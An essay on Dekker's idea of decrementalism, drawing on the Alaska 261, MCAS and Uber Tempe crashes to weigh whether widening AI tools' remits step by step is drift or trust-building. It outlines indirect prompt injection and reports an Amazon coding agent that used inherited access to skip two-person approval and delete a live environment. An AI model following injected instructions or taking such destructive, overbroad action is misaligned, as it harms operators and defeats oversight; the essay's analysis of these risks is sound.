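# Decrementalism and the step-by-step expansion of tasks delegated to AI systems

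## Dekker's account of how small steps lead away from a safety standard

In the study of accidents, decrementalism is the process by which an organization moves away from a safety standard in small steps. The people who approve each step compare it with the practice just before it and lose sight of the original standard, so each step looks minor even though the sum can be large. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who drew much of his thinking from airline accidents, treats decrementalism as one feature of what he calls drift into failure, a slow movement of normal, successful work towards an accident.

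Dekker's idea bears on how organizations use AI tools. A firm usually approves such a tool for certain tasks, with certain safeguards. Later it may give the tool another task, access to another system, or permission to act without being asked or without a person checking first. Some people see this expansion as the same drift that Dekker describes in aviation. Others think that granting a little more after each success is the sensible way to build trust in a tool, and a few doubt that "drift" explains much about accidents at all. All of these positions depend on exactly what Dekker claims.

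### The term and its place in the theory

The term "decrementalism" comes from Dekker's book *Drift into Failure* (2011). In its description of the book, the publisher, Routledge, mentions a broken jackscrew in an airliner's tail alongside the collapse of sub-prime lending, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The podcaster Adam Hawkins, in an episode on the book for software developers, lists decrementalism among its five factors, right after production pressure.

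Two years later Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, a chapter for managers, repeated the list of five but called this item "incrementalism, or small steps". He still used the older word in his definition, writing that "each next decrement is only a small deviation from the previously accepted norm". He added that people rely on continued success as a guarantee of future safety. Both terms fit because each increment in the hours between inspections is also a decrement in the safety that the inspections provided.

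Drift has four other features. Scarcity and competition keep pressing people to save time and money. Sensitive dependence on initial conditions means that a minor early choice has large effects later. Unruly technology behaves in use in ways nobody can fully predict. The protective structure, which includes regulators, boards and committees, can itself contribute to the drift.

Dekker's 2004 paper *Why we need new accident models* had already set out the theory's distinctive claim, that ordinary people doing ordinary work in ordinary organizations produce the drift as they try to stay both safe and in business. He calls this the "banality of accidents" and denies that a huge misjudgment must come first. If he is right, a search for rule-breakers or reckless managers will miss the drift while it is happening, because each decision made sense to the people who made it, given the information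 they had.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

Dekker's main example in the 2004 paper is the crash of an Alaska Airlines MD-83, one of the MD-80 family of airliners. It fell into the Pacific near Anacapa Island, California, on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The jackscrew assembly in the tail had failed. This assembly tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small rear wing that controls whether the nose points up or down. To move the stabilizer, a motor turns a long screw inside an aluminium bronze nut. The nut is softer than the screw, so nearly all the wear happens on the nut's threads. On the MD-80, no other structure holds the stabilizer in place if those threads give way.

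Two maintenance tasks protected the nut. Mechanics greased the assembly, because dry threads wear roughly ten times as fast as greased ones. Less often, they did an end-play check, in which they pulled on the stabilizer with a special tool and measured, in thousandths of an inch, how far the screw could shift inside the nut. More play means thinner threads. The airline tied most such tasks to its regular maintenance visits, from the light and frequent A check to the heavy C check, so a longer gap between visits also meant a longer gap between the tasks tied to them.

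The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced both intervals through the airline's maintenance records. The figures, in flight hours, come from its report *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003).

| Date | Greasing the jackscrew | End-play check |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early figures | 300–350 hours (certification documents, 1964); 600–900 hours (first maintenance plan) | 3,600 hours (first maintenance plan) |
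| March 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| March 1987 | 500 | no change recorded |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months, about 6,400 |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | no change recorded |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | no change recorded |
| April 1996 | no change recorded | 30 months, about 9,550 |
| July 1996 | 8 months, about 2,550 | no change recorded |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

From 1987 to 1996 the airline increased the interval between greasings more than fivefold, in four steps of 100, 20, 33 and 59 percent, each relative to the interval in force at the time. Dekker's picture of tiny departures fits the 1991 and 1994 increases well enough, but it fits the doubling in 1988 less well. The airline had also shortened the interval in 1987, from 700 hours to 500. Dekker leaves out this step, since he gives 1,000 hours for that year.

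The total increase also depends on the starting point. At the time of the crash, the interval was seven to eight and a half times as long as in the 1964 certification documents, three to four times as long as in the manufacturer's first maintenance plan, and about three and a half times as long as in the airline's own practice in 1985. All of these increases are large, but the highest figure alone makes the change look more dramatic than the airline's records support.

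The last steps looked smaller than they were because the intervals were set in months, while threads wear with use and hardly at all with time. In April 1996 the end-play interval went from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15 percent. But the airline had begun to fly its aircraft more, so the interval grew by about half when measured in flight hours. At the time, Alaska was the only US carrier that set these two intervals by the calendar alone.

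How the airline justified its steps matters as much as their size. To support extending the C-check interval in 1996, it studied the records of five of its little over 40 aircraft and sent the result to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the change about a month later. Nobody considered the jackscrew's end-play check separately. Because of the study, the airline left two greasing tasks elsewhere on the aircraft out of the extension, since those parts had a history of trouble. The jackscrew had no such history in the sample, so the interval for its check was extended with the rest.

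The airline justified its 1996 greasing interval of 2,550 hours by pointing to the manufacturer's recommendation, which had itself recently been extended to 3,600 hours or 15 months, whichever came first. The airline's interval looked cautious by comparison. But an industry review had produced the 3,600-hour figure without considering the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers did not know about the change. The FAA official who chaired the review testified that reliability data from the airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval, but also that the reviewers had extended the whole C-check package without analysing each task in it. NTSB investigators could not establish what justification, if any, the airline offered in 1988, 1991 and 1994.

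In September 1991, after a survey prompted by a badly worn nut at another airline, the manufacturer sent operators a letter reminding them that it still recommended greasing every 600 hours. Alaska's maintenance department received the letter when the airline's interval was 1,200 hours. Three years later, the airline raised it to 1,600.

The last chance to catch the wear came in September 1997, at the airline's base in Oakland. A mechanic and an inspector measured an end play of 0.040 inch, the maximum allowed, on the aircraft that later crashed. The manufacturer had expected 0.0265 inch after 30,000 flight hours, and this aircraft had flown under 18,000. The inspector wrote that the nut needed replacing. Three days later a lead mechanic struck that out, on the ground that a reading at the limit was within the limit, and ordered a second check, which gave 0.033 inch five times in a row. The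 aircraft left with the old nut in place, and someone wrote "so far so good" in that night's shift log. The check was also unreliable, as the NTSB later found that its readings could be off by as much as 0.030 inch in either direction.

The next end-play check was due in March 2000. By the end of January the aircraft had flown nearly 9,000 hours since the last one. If the airline had kept to the manufacturer's interval of 7,000 or 7,200 hours, mechanics would have measured the threads again before the crash.

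Search crews raised the screw from the seabed with strips of the nut's threads wrapped around it. About 90 percent of the threads' thickness had worn away. Investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw or inside the nut, and the passage for fresh grease held a dry, black, clay-like residue. The records listed a greasing four months earlier. Four months of dry running could not have caused so much wear, so investigators concluded that mechanics had missed or botched more than one greasing.

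This last finding means that the drift to a longer greasing interval explains only part of the nut's wear. Other MD-80s in the fleet flew on the same eight-month schedule without excessive wear, which indicates that a proper greasing lasted that long. The longer interval reduced the margin, the distance between present practice and the point at which serious harm becomes likely. One missed greasing meant about 1,000 hours between coats on the 1987 schedule and about 5,100 on the 1996 schedule. The end-play checks that might have revealed the damage had also become rarer over those years. The NTSB therefore counted the extensions of both the greasing and end-play check intervals, and the FAA's approval of them, as direct causes of the excessive wear and as contributors to the accident.

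It also found poor work. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing thought the job took about an hour, while Boeing's estimate was about four and a half person-hours, and he could not recall checking whether grease came out at the top of the nut. Dekker stresses the conditions instead. The mechanic worked outdoors at night from the basket of a lift truck, wearing a headlamp and reaching through openings that barely fit one hand. Airline staff had long regarded these conditions as normal. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different remedies, since retraining one mechanic would not make the openings larger.

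In 1997 the airline switched to a new type of grease before the manufacturer had finished testing it, and its managers could not later explain how the switch took effect without the required signatures. This broke procedure more plainly than anything in the table. The approved steps did harm, but the investigators ruled out the new grease as a factor in the wear.

### The two beliefs that keep the process going

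Two beliefs sit inside Dekker's definition, and drift needs both of them.

In Dekker's account, people judge each step away from the original norm against the step before it, and each success becomes the basis for departing a little further. The steps compound. If each one lengthens a maintenance interval by a fraction *r* of its current value, then after *n* steps the interval has grown by a factor of (1 + *r*)ⁿ. A manager who would refuse to double an interval but accepts 20 percent increases will have doubled it after four of them. No document in the investigation records anyone at Alaska Airlines approving a move from 500 hours to 2,550. People there approved 1,000 hours, then 1,200, then 1,600, and then a task card that set the interval at eight months, or about 2,550 hours.

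The moving reference point also changes what counts as a problem. In 1987 a jackscrew that had gone 2,000 hours without grease would have been far overdue, and a mechanic who noticed might have reported it. Ten years later, 2,000 hours was within the schedule. Dekker concludes from such changes that incident reports in very safe industries may give little warning of the next big accident, because the conditions that lead to it no longer look like incidents to anyone.

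The other belief is that continued success shows the present practice to be safe. Dekker answers that success may owe little to the decisions people credit for it. A landing can be safe, or a jackscrew can go on working, because of chance variation and circumstances outside anyone's control. The crash investigators found from the paperwork that Alaska and the FAA had apparently reasoned this way, taking the absence of any significant maintenance history for the jackscrew as sufficient reason to check it less often. The NTSB rejected this as a general rule for critical tasks and asked for technical data showing that a longer interval would create no hazard. When a part wears slowly, years can pass between lengthening the interval and the first visible sign of trouble.

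Either belief alone would do less damage. A manager who compared each interval only with the last one but demanded engineering evidence for every extension would probably have stopped short of 2,550 hours. A manager who trusted a clean record but kept the first interval in mind would at least have noticed that a record built up at 500-hour intervals was being used to justify one five times as long.

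Dekker attributes the persistence of the second belief to an imbalance in feedback. The savings from a step are immediate and easy to measure, but the loss of safety margin is not. By a rough calculation from Boeing's estimate for the greasing, an aircraft needs twenty greasings over 10,000 flight hours on the 500-hour schedule and about four on the 2,550-hour schedule, which saves some 70 person-hours per aircraft as well as time on the ground. The extra wear that a missed greasing would now cause is not recorded in the accounts, and with each safe landing the airline seems to operate as safely as before and more cheaply.

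It is unclear how much of this imbalance is inevitable. Part of it came from decisions about what to record. Before July 2000, mechanics did not have to record an end-play reading that fell within the limits, so nobody could follow the wear of a single nut from one check to the next. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that airlines keep these readings permanently for each aircraft and calculate wear rates from them. Such a record would have made the loss of margin measurable, though still harder to see than the savings.

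In the 2013 chapter, Dekker suggests that organizations use small steps as experiments instead of avoiding them. Critics have questioned whether calling a history of such steps "drift" adds anything to the facts.

### Vaughan and Rasmussen before him

Dekker built on two earlier accounts. One was *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not burn them. From 1981 on, engineers found scorched or eroded rings on some boosters after flight. They analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle kept flying. Over time, they came to expect erosion that they had once considered an anomaly. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this process the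 normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal because no disaster has followed.

In *Normalisation, Drift, and Inversion*, a paper on institutional failure, Fox reads Vaughan's study as showing that deviance can become normal without any formal decision to accept it. In the case of Flight 261, by contrast, the airline formally changed its maintenance intervals on task cards, and the regulator accepted at least the 1996 changes. Vaughan mostly examines how people came to reinterpret warning signs, whereas the airline had few warning signs from the jackscrew before 1997. Decrementalism covers cases in which the written rule changes.

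Dekker's idea that the steps tend to go in one direction comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. In Rasmussen's 1997 model, everyday work shifts within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first the organization goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third accidents happen. Management's demand for efficiency pushes work away from the first boundary and people's wish to save effort pushes it away from the second, so both push it towards the third. Usually nobody knows exactly where the third boundary is until someone has crossed it. Dekker quotes a later version by Rasmussen and Inge Svedung, who describe accidents as the effect of a "systematic migration of organizational behavior" under pressure to cut costs. The two beliefs explain how a group of competent people gets through a long series of approvals without anyone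 objecting, which the model explains less well.

### Two kinds of step for an AI tool

An organization takes a step when it expands what an AI tool is allowed to do, either by adding a task or by removing or weakening a check. A check is any point at which a person or another system can stop or correct the tool before its action takes effect.

The jackscrew illustrates only a decline in checking. It held up the same stabilizer in 2000 as in 1985, but people greased and measured it less often. Dekker's 2013 chapter describes a case that involved both less checking and new tasks. The Gaussian copula, a finance formula that David Li published in 2000, expressed as a single number the likelihood that two pools of loans would default together. Banks, bond investors and rating agencies applied it to more and more securities, which amounted to giving it new tasks. According to Dekker, once they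 trusted the number, they no longer felt a need to check the quality of the underlying loans. He attributes the trouble to what grew up around the equation, rather than to the equation itself or any single decision to use it.

Adding a task can be a mundane decision. For example, a letting agency uses an AI tool to draft replies to tenants about repair appointments, and an employee reads each draft before it goes out. After a few months without complaints, the agency has the tool draft replies about late rent as well. The employee still reads every draft, but the letters now concern money and the threat of eviction, so a wrong sentence does more harm.

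Checks can be removed in small steps. Suppose a small company uses an AI tool to read invoices and prepare payments, and a clerk approves each payment. The clerk rarely finds a mistake, so the manager lets payments under £100 go out without approval. Later, the manager considers raising the limit to £250. This changes only one number relative to previous practice, meaning how the company used the tool just before this step. But it moves the company further from the original baseline, meaning the tasks, checks and accepted level of risk that the company relied on when it first approved the tool. Under that baseline, a person looked at every invoice before any money was paid. The company can easily count the minutes the clerk saves, but it cannot easily count the wrong payments the clerk would have caught unless somebody kept a tally while the clerk was still checking.

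The two kinds of step can also happen together without anyone intending it. If the employee at the letting agency has the same half hour each day for both the rent letters and the repair letters, they read each draft more quickly than they did when the agency first approved the tool, so the check is weaker.

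## The case that widening an AI tool's remit is drift

An AI tool's remit is everything it may do, including the tasks it takes on, the systems it can reach and the actions it can take without being asked. The letting agency widened its tool's remit when it added rent letters, and the small company did so when it let payments under £100 go out without approval. Several writers on AI argue that organizations that keep making such changes are drifting the way Dekker's airline did.

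The security researcher Johann Rehberger made this case in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, whose title borrows Vaughan's term. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted its main passages in a blog post of the same title. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not. A model does not always follow its instructions, especially when an attacker has written part of what it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the tool that reads it follows them as if its user had typed them. Companies nevertheless let such output set off actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and they relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger writes that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the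 presence of robust security".

Rehberger's version is harsher than Dekker's because it includes an attacker. A jackscrew's threads wear at some rate whatever the airline does with the savings, but an attacker chooses when to act and has little reason to target a tool that only drafts repair letters. Once the tool can pay invoices, anyone who can send the company an invoice can put text in front of the tool and might get money by doing so. The expansion that the tool's clean record seemed to justify may therefore give new people a reason to attack it.

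The lack of a major accident weakens Rehberger's argument, as Willison partly concedes. Willison wrote in December 2025 that he had long worried whether anyone would care about prompt injection when no headline-grabbing case had caused real economic harm. A sceptic can take the lack of such cases to mean that the danger is small. But the drift view also predicts a period without accidents before a serious one, so the lack of cases alone can't settle the question.

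### What carries over from AI laboratories to the users of their tools

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, develop the idea at greater length, but for the companies that build AI systems. They take four mechanisms from research on past disasters and trace them through Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The first is production pressure, which leads people to treat safety work as an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove there is a danger. The second is false assurance from prior success, the trust in a clean record that Dekker also describes. The third is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, which happens when a regulator and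 the firms it regulates grow comfortable with each other.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four factors are at work in the leading AI laboratories at once. A handful of companies are racing one another amid the rivalry between the United States and China. Each model that passes its tests and goes into use without a catastrophe makes it harder to ask for stricter standards for the next one. Safety researchers may document a problem but lack the power to stop a release. The companies also write, run and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain their own launches. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing employees doing much of the FAA's certification work on the 737 MAX.

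False assurance, production pressure and structural secrecy all apply to a letting agency, though little else described above does. The agency is not in a race between great powers, and oversight can hardly erode where no outsider ever looked at the tool. False assurance arises because a manager can misread six months without complaints as easily as a laboratory can misread a successful launch. Production pressure comes from a backlog or an unfilled vacancy. Structural secrecy arises on a small scale when an employee quietly corrects a wrong figure in every tenth rent letter and the manager, who is thinking of dropping the review, does not know about the corrections.

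The paper's most general claim is that normalization works through rule-following, so any organization can complete all its safety processes and still drift. If that is right, another approval form will not help much when people fill it in by looking at how the tool performed last month.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove little. They write that the full record of a normalization of deviance exists only after the failure, and that "consistency is not proof". The departures of safety researchers and the revisions of laboratories' safety policies fit their account, but they also fit an account in which the companies are learning. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether a company's revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or the actions of its competitors, which would point to normalizing deviance. As far as they know, nobody has yet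 applied this test to the laboratories' published policies, and they list it as future work.

The same test would work on a smaller organization that kept dated notes of its steps. Suppose the small company raised its payment limit to £250. It matters whether the manager did so after counting the errors the clerk had caught, or in the week the clerk went on leave and invoices piled up.

The authors object to expansion in stages when moving on is the default and stopping requires evidence of failure, not to staged expansion as such. They want each advance to depend on positive evidence of safety, and they want the power to halt to belong to different people from the power to ship.

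### Where Dekker's account fits closely and where it fits loosely

Decrementalism's two central beliefs fit AI delegation almost exactly. A manager considering one more task for a tool naturally compares it with what the tool already does, and the tool's record so far is the obvious argument for adding the task. Scarcity and competition fit equally well, because organizations usually buy such tools to save staff time.

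Dekker's mechanism fits AI tools less closely on the size of the steps. Alaska Airlines changed one number, the hours between greasings, so anyone with the records could add up the total change. Increases in a payment limit can be added up in the same way. But there is no common scale for adding rent letters to repair letters, or permission to read a database to permission to change it. Ticking one box in a settings menu may be a very large step. Dekker's mechanism depends on steps small enough to pass without much thought. For AI tools it needs a slight amendment, because even a large step can escape notice if it is easy to take.

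Dekker also says that minor early choices can have large effects later. With an AI tool, one such choice is which account it works under. If an organization sets up the tool with an employee's own login because that is quickest, the tool can reach everything the employee can. This does no harm while the tool only drafts letters, but each later task starts with the same access.

The idea of unruly technology fits AI better than it fits the jackscrew. Engineers had an expected wear rate for the jackscrew's nut and a gauge to measure it with, even if the gauge was poor. An organization that gives a language model a new task usually has no equivalent of either. But the comparison also has a flaw that favours the people widening the remit, because the nut's threads only get thinner, whereas a vendor may replace the model behind a tool with a better one. Removing a check from a tool that has improved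 need not reduce the safety margin, so a critic who calls the change drift has to show that the risk grew, not only that there was less checking.

The protective structure is the part of the drift account that fits least well. In aviation, regulators and boards leave written records of their approvals, but in a small firm the person who approves the AI tool's wider remit often also benefits from it, and there is no separate overseer whose judgment could be corrupted.

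### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Holders of the drift view can point to automated systems whose authority grew in this way before AI agents were widely discussed. One is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), fixed-rule software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the surface that the worn jackscrew had held on Flight 261. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the noses of two airliners down repeatedly. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

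According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing first meant MCAS to act only in rare situations, with the nose pitched steeply upward. Engineers designed it for high-speed windup turns, in which the pilot keeps tightening the turn, then modified it for low-speed flight at steep angles, where the aircraft tended to pitch up. During development they also gave it more authority over the stabilizer and made it rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Barkett and colleagues report that each change was assessed and found acceptable.

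After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, chaired by Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. In his cover letter to the panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Hart wrote that MCAS had evolved "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication was part of the reason the consequences of that change went unaddressed.

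The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for certifying a modified version of an existing aircraft, which requires the manufacturer to reassess only the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. The team concluded that this process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. As MCAS changed, Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments, and nobody identified how much the changes might add to the crew's workload. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted to the FAA.

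Information also failed to reach people who might have assessed the aircraft as a whole. MCAS was removed from the draft pilot operating manual during certification, so the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully know about the system. The FAA as a whole knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. Members of the review recommended that the FAA assess aircraft functions "not in an incremental and fragmented manner, but holistically at the aircraft level".

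The FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the aircraft listed three features of MCAS among the safety issues: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and the amount of authority it had over the stabilizer. These faults made each other worse, because one bad sensor reading could trigger the system, which could then act again, with a strong effect each time. An engineer who looked at any one feature alone could miss how they combined.

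The MCAS case strongly supports half of Dekker's account. People judged changes one by one and lost sight of the total, even though qualified engineers wrote assessments. The case gives less support to the idea that success drives the process, because Boeing expanded MCAS during development, before any airline had flown it. Past success still played a part, through decades of mostly good cooperation between Boeing and the FAA. Barkett and colleagues argue that trust built up over those years had replaced independent checking.

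An organization can quickly reproduce this fault with an AI tool. It may test the tool on drafting letters, approve it separately for looking up tenants' payment records, and later approve it for sending routine letters without review. All three assessments are satisfactory, but none covers a tool that reads payment records and writes to tenants about them unsupervised.

### Uber's test cars before the death in Tempe

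On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car with a person in the driver's seat struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators found that Uber's self-driving division had at first put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat beside the driver with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. Uber had removed this second person, and with them a check on the system.

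In September and October 2017 the company merged the two jobs into one. It told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs. The woman in the driver's seat in Tempe had started training as an event tagger and switched to training as a sole operator on 25 October 2017.

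That description makes the step sound like a staffing change that followed an improvement in equipment. The tablet took over the tagger's official job of taking notes, so a manager could believe it had replaced the tagger. But a second person in the car can also watch the road and see whether the driver is watching it, which the tablet did not do. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its safety rules, which is much easier to do from the next seat.

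Few other safeguards could make up for an operator who stopped watching the road. Managers could review video from a camera facing the operator, but the company told investigators that they did so infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The division had no safety department and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB told a Senate committee that the company had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing their functions.

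The driving system's design made the remaining operator more important. When the system recognized an emergency, it held off braking for one second to avoid violent stops for false alarms. It did not alert the operator to the delay, although she was meant to be the main safeguard in those moments. In Tempe the sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never as a pedestrian. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator had a clear line of sight throughout, and police later concluded that she had probably been streaming a television show on her phone.

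The NTSB concluded, as Automotive Fleet reported, that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In its view, removing the second operator had made Uber's ineffective oversight worse. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that a second operator would have saved the pedestrian. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car, and this time it explicitly required the one in the passenger seat to watch the road and the system as well as take notes.

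The Uber case is an incomplete example of decrementalism. Its central change was a single, substantial step from two observers to one. The company's stated reasons to investigators were the size of its fleet and the simplicity of the tablet, not a clean record. The case does show how a company can remove a check without thinking of it as one. A clerk who approves payments may likewise notice a supplier's changed bank details or a duplicated order, although nobody listed these among the clerk's duties. Once the company automates the approval, nobody checks for them.

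### The 695 incidents and Amazon's Kiro

Evidence about AI agents themselves, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, is newer and thinner. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University searched two public databases of AI failures, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for agent products, a tag marking agents, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against their news sources and kept the 695 that involved a deployed agent, actual harm, and a breakdown between the agent and the people dealing with it.

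Two of the researchers read a random 200 of these incidents and described in a sentence or two what had gone wrong in each. They grouped the descriptions and revised the groups with colleagues over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 types of failure, several of which can occur in one incident. They also recorded how much the agent was doing on its own. In 453 incidents, which they classed as low autonomy, a person took part at each contribution the agent made. In the other 242, the agent led and people only delegated, approved or observed. When the two researchers coded 139 incidents separately, they agreed closely on both the types of failure and the level of autonomy.

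The type closest to drift is "overextension of delegated authority", in which permission given for one purpose is extended to other activities. It accounts for 44 incidents, 16 at low autonomy and 28 at high. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, so passwords and internal code remained accessible.

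Unlike the managers at Alaska Airlines, nobody in the incidents that Wang and colleagues describe under this heading decided to widen anything. Permissions stayed in place after the circumstances that justified them had passed, which is closer to the process Vaughan described.

Their example at high autonomy is Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon. By their account, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, assigned Kiro to fix a bug in December 2025. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, taking a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

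The Financial Times first reported the story in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions, and that in this case the engineers had not needed the usual second approval. They also said that the company wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, which is as clear an example of production pressure as any in the laboratories.

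Amazon disputes the interpretation. It says that a misconfigured role caused the outage, that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization before acting by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Wang and colleagues repeat the newspaper's claim that this was at least the second such disruption. Amazon denies that a second event hit AWS, and a spokesperson told the technology news site GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

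On either account, one person's overly broad access became the agent's access, and a control that relied on two people did not stop it. The public record does not include the history of that role. The Kiro case is a clear case of drift if engineers added permissions to the role one at a time, each for a good reason, but an ordinary configuration error, as Amazon says, if someone set it up wrongly on a single day. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the second approval had previously been customary but not required.

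A better match for Dekker is a case the study lists under people who become dependent on an agent. A Tesla driver had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip the system was on for 37 of the 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The driver was the check on the system, and that check weakened over months in which the system worked as expected, without anyone removing it. Wang and colleagues accordingly count a long record of operating without incident among the safeguards that their incidents show to be unreliable, along with approval steps that people come to approve without checking.

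None of this shows how often widening a remit ends badly. Wang and colleagues say that their counts describe what people reported and do not estimate how common a failure is in use, and they draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. Journalists may simply find an agent that exceeds its remit more newsworthy than an assistant that leaks information, which could explain why overextension appears in about 12 percent of the high-autonomy incidents and 4 percent of the others. The search also missed cases. The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which implies about 230 in all.

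Even a complete collection would not settle the question, because both databases record only incidents. An organization that gave its AI tool ten new tasks over two years without problems would appear in neither, so the 44 incidents may have come from a few hundred widenings or from many millions. The MCAS and Uber car cases have the same limitation, since investigators examined them so closely because people had died.

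## The case that widening step by step is the right way to earn trust

In the opposing view, expanding an AI tool's tasks in small steps is itself a safety measure. The model case is an organization that gives its tool ten new tasks over two years without trouble. Small steps look better than the alternatives, which are to keep the tool on its first task forever and lose whatever else it might do well, or to hand over the whole job on the first day and rely on tests run beforehand.

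A small step limits the damage one mistake can do. When the small company lets payments under £100 go out without approval, no single unapproved payment can cost it more than £100. If the tool tends to pay duplicate invoices, the company will probably find out over small sums. A company that dropped the clerk's approval for every payment at once might discover the same fault when the tool paid a £40,000 invoice twice.

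Expanding step by step also produces evidence that a test before launch cannot. Testing the letting agency's tool on fifty old repair requests would not show how tenants reply to its letters. Once the letters go out, some tenants reply with photographs, or ask about their rent in the middle of a complaint about the boiler.

### Dekker on small steps as experiments

Dekker, who named drift, makes much of this case himself. In a 2013 chapter, he argues that a technology in a complex setting is never finished, and that people who declare it operational are responding mostly to their own organizational and political constraints. He therefore advises managers to treat an unruly technology as a tool for discovery. Small steps then become "small experiments", which can teach an organization something important without necessarily doing great damage.

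He also sees small steps as chances to stop and reflect, which come up often because organizations adapt all the time. People get less defensive when asked to reconsider a minor change than a momentous decision, and a minor change may be easier to reverse. He suggests that this could leave room to decide against taking a step.

But Alaska Airlines also moved in small steps, and it learned very little from them because nobody collected data on how each longer maintenance interval affected the jackscrew.

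Dekker weakens his own suggestion by adding that insiders often no longer see the small steps, or no longer think them significant. The people best placed to reflect on a step are therefore the least likely to notice it. He recommends bringing in people from other workplaces, whose idea of what is normal has not shifted in the same way. He also wants regulators who can work out where else an organization's small steps might lead. The chapter doesn't describe an organization that did any of this successfully. Its one example of a discovery is David Li's dismay at how popular his copula formula had become, which Dekker considers information that people could have used.

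### Watson's model of partners who start small

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999) gives a formal version of the argument for business partners. It models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is reliable. Together they set the stakes of their dealings, which can change over time, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray the other. Watson studies the most efficient equilibria, meaning the patterns of behaviour that neither partner would gain by abandoning alone and that leave no way to make every kind of partner better off. In these equilibria, the partners generally start small and let the stakes grow, and the unreliable ones reveal themselves quickly. Two reliable partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

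A simplified example, in which only one side is in doubt, shows why. An importer thinks a new supplier is equally likely to be honest or a cheat. An honest supplier brings the importer a profit of 40 percent of the order, and a cheat keeps the money. On an order of £10,000, the importer has an even chance of gaining £4,000 or losing £10,000, an average loss of £3,000, so it should refuse. Suppose it first places an order of £1,000 and follows up with £10,000 only if the goods arrive. If the supplier is a cheat and keeps the £1,000, the importer loses only that and stops. If the supplier is honest, the importer gains £400 and then £4,000, so its average gain across the two cases is £1,700.

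A more pessimistic importer can start with smaller orders. If only one supplier in twenty is honest, nineteen lost orders of £100 still cost less than the profit on one £10,000 order from the honest supplier.

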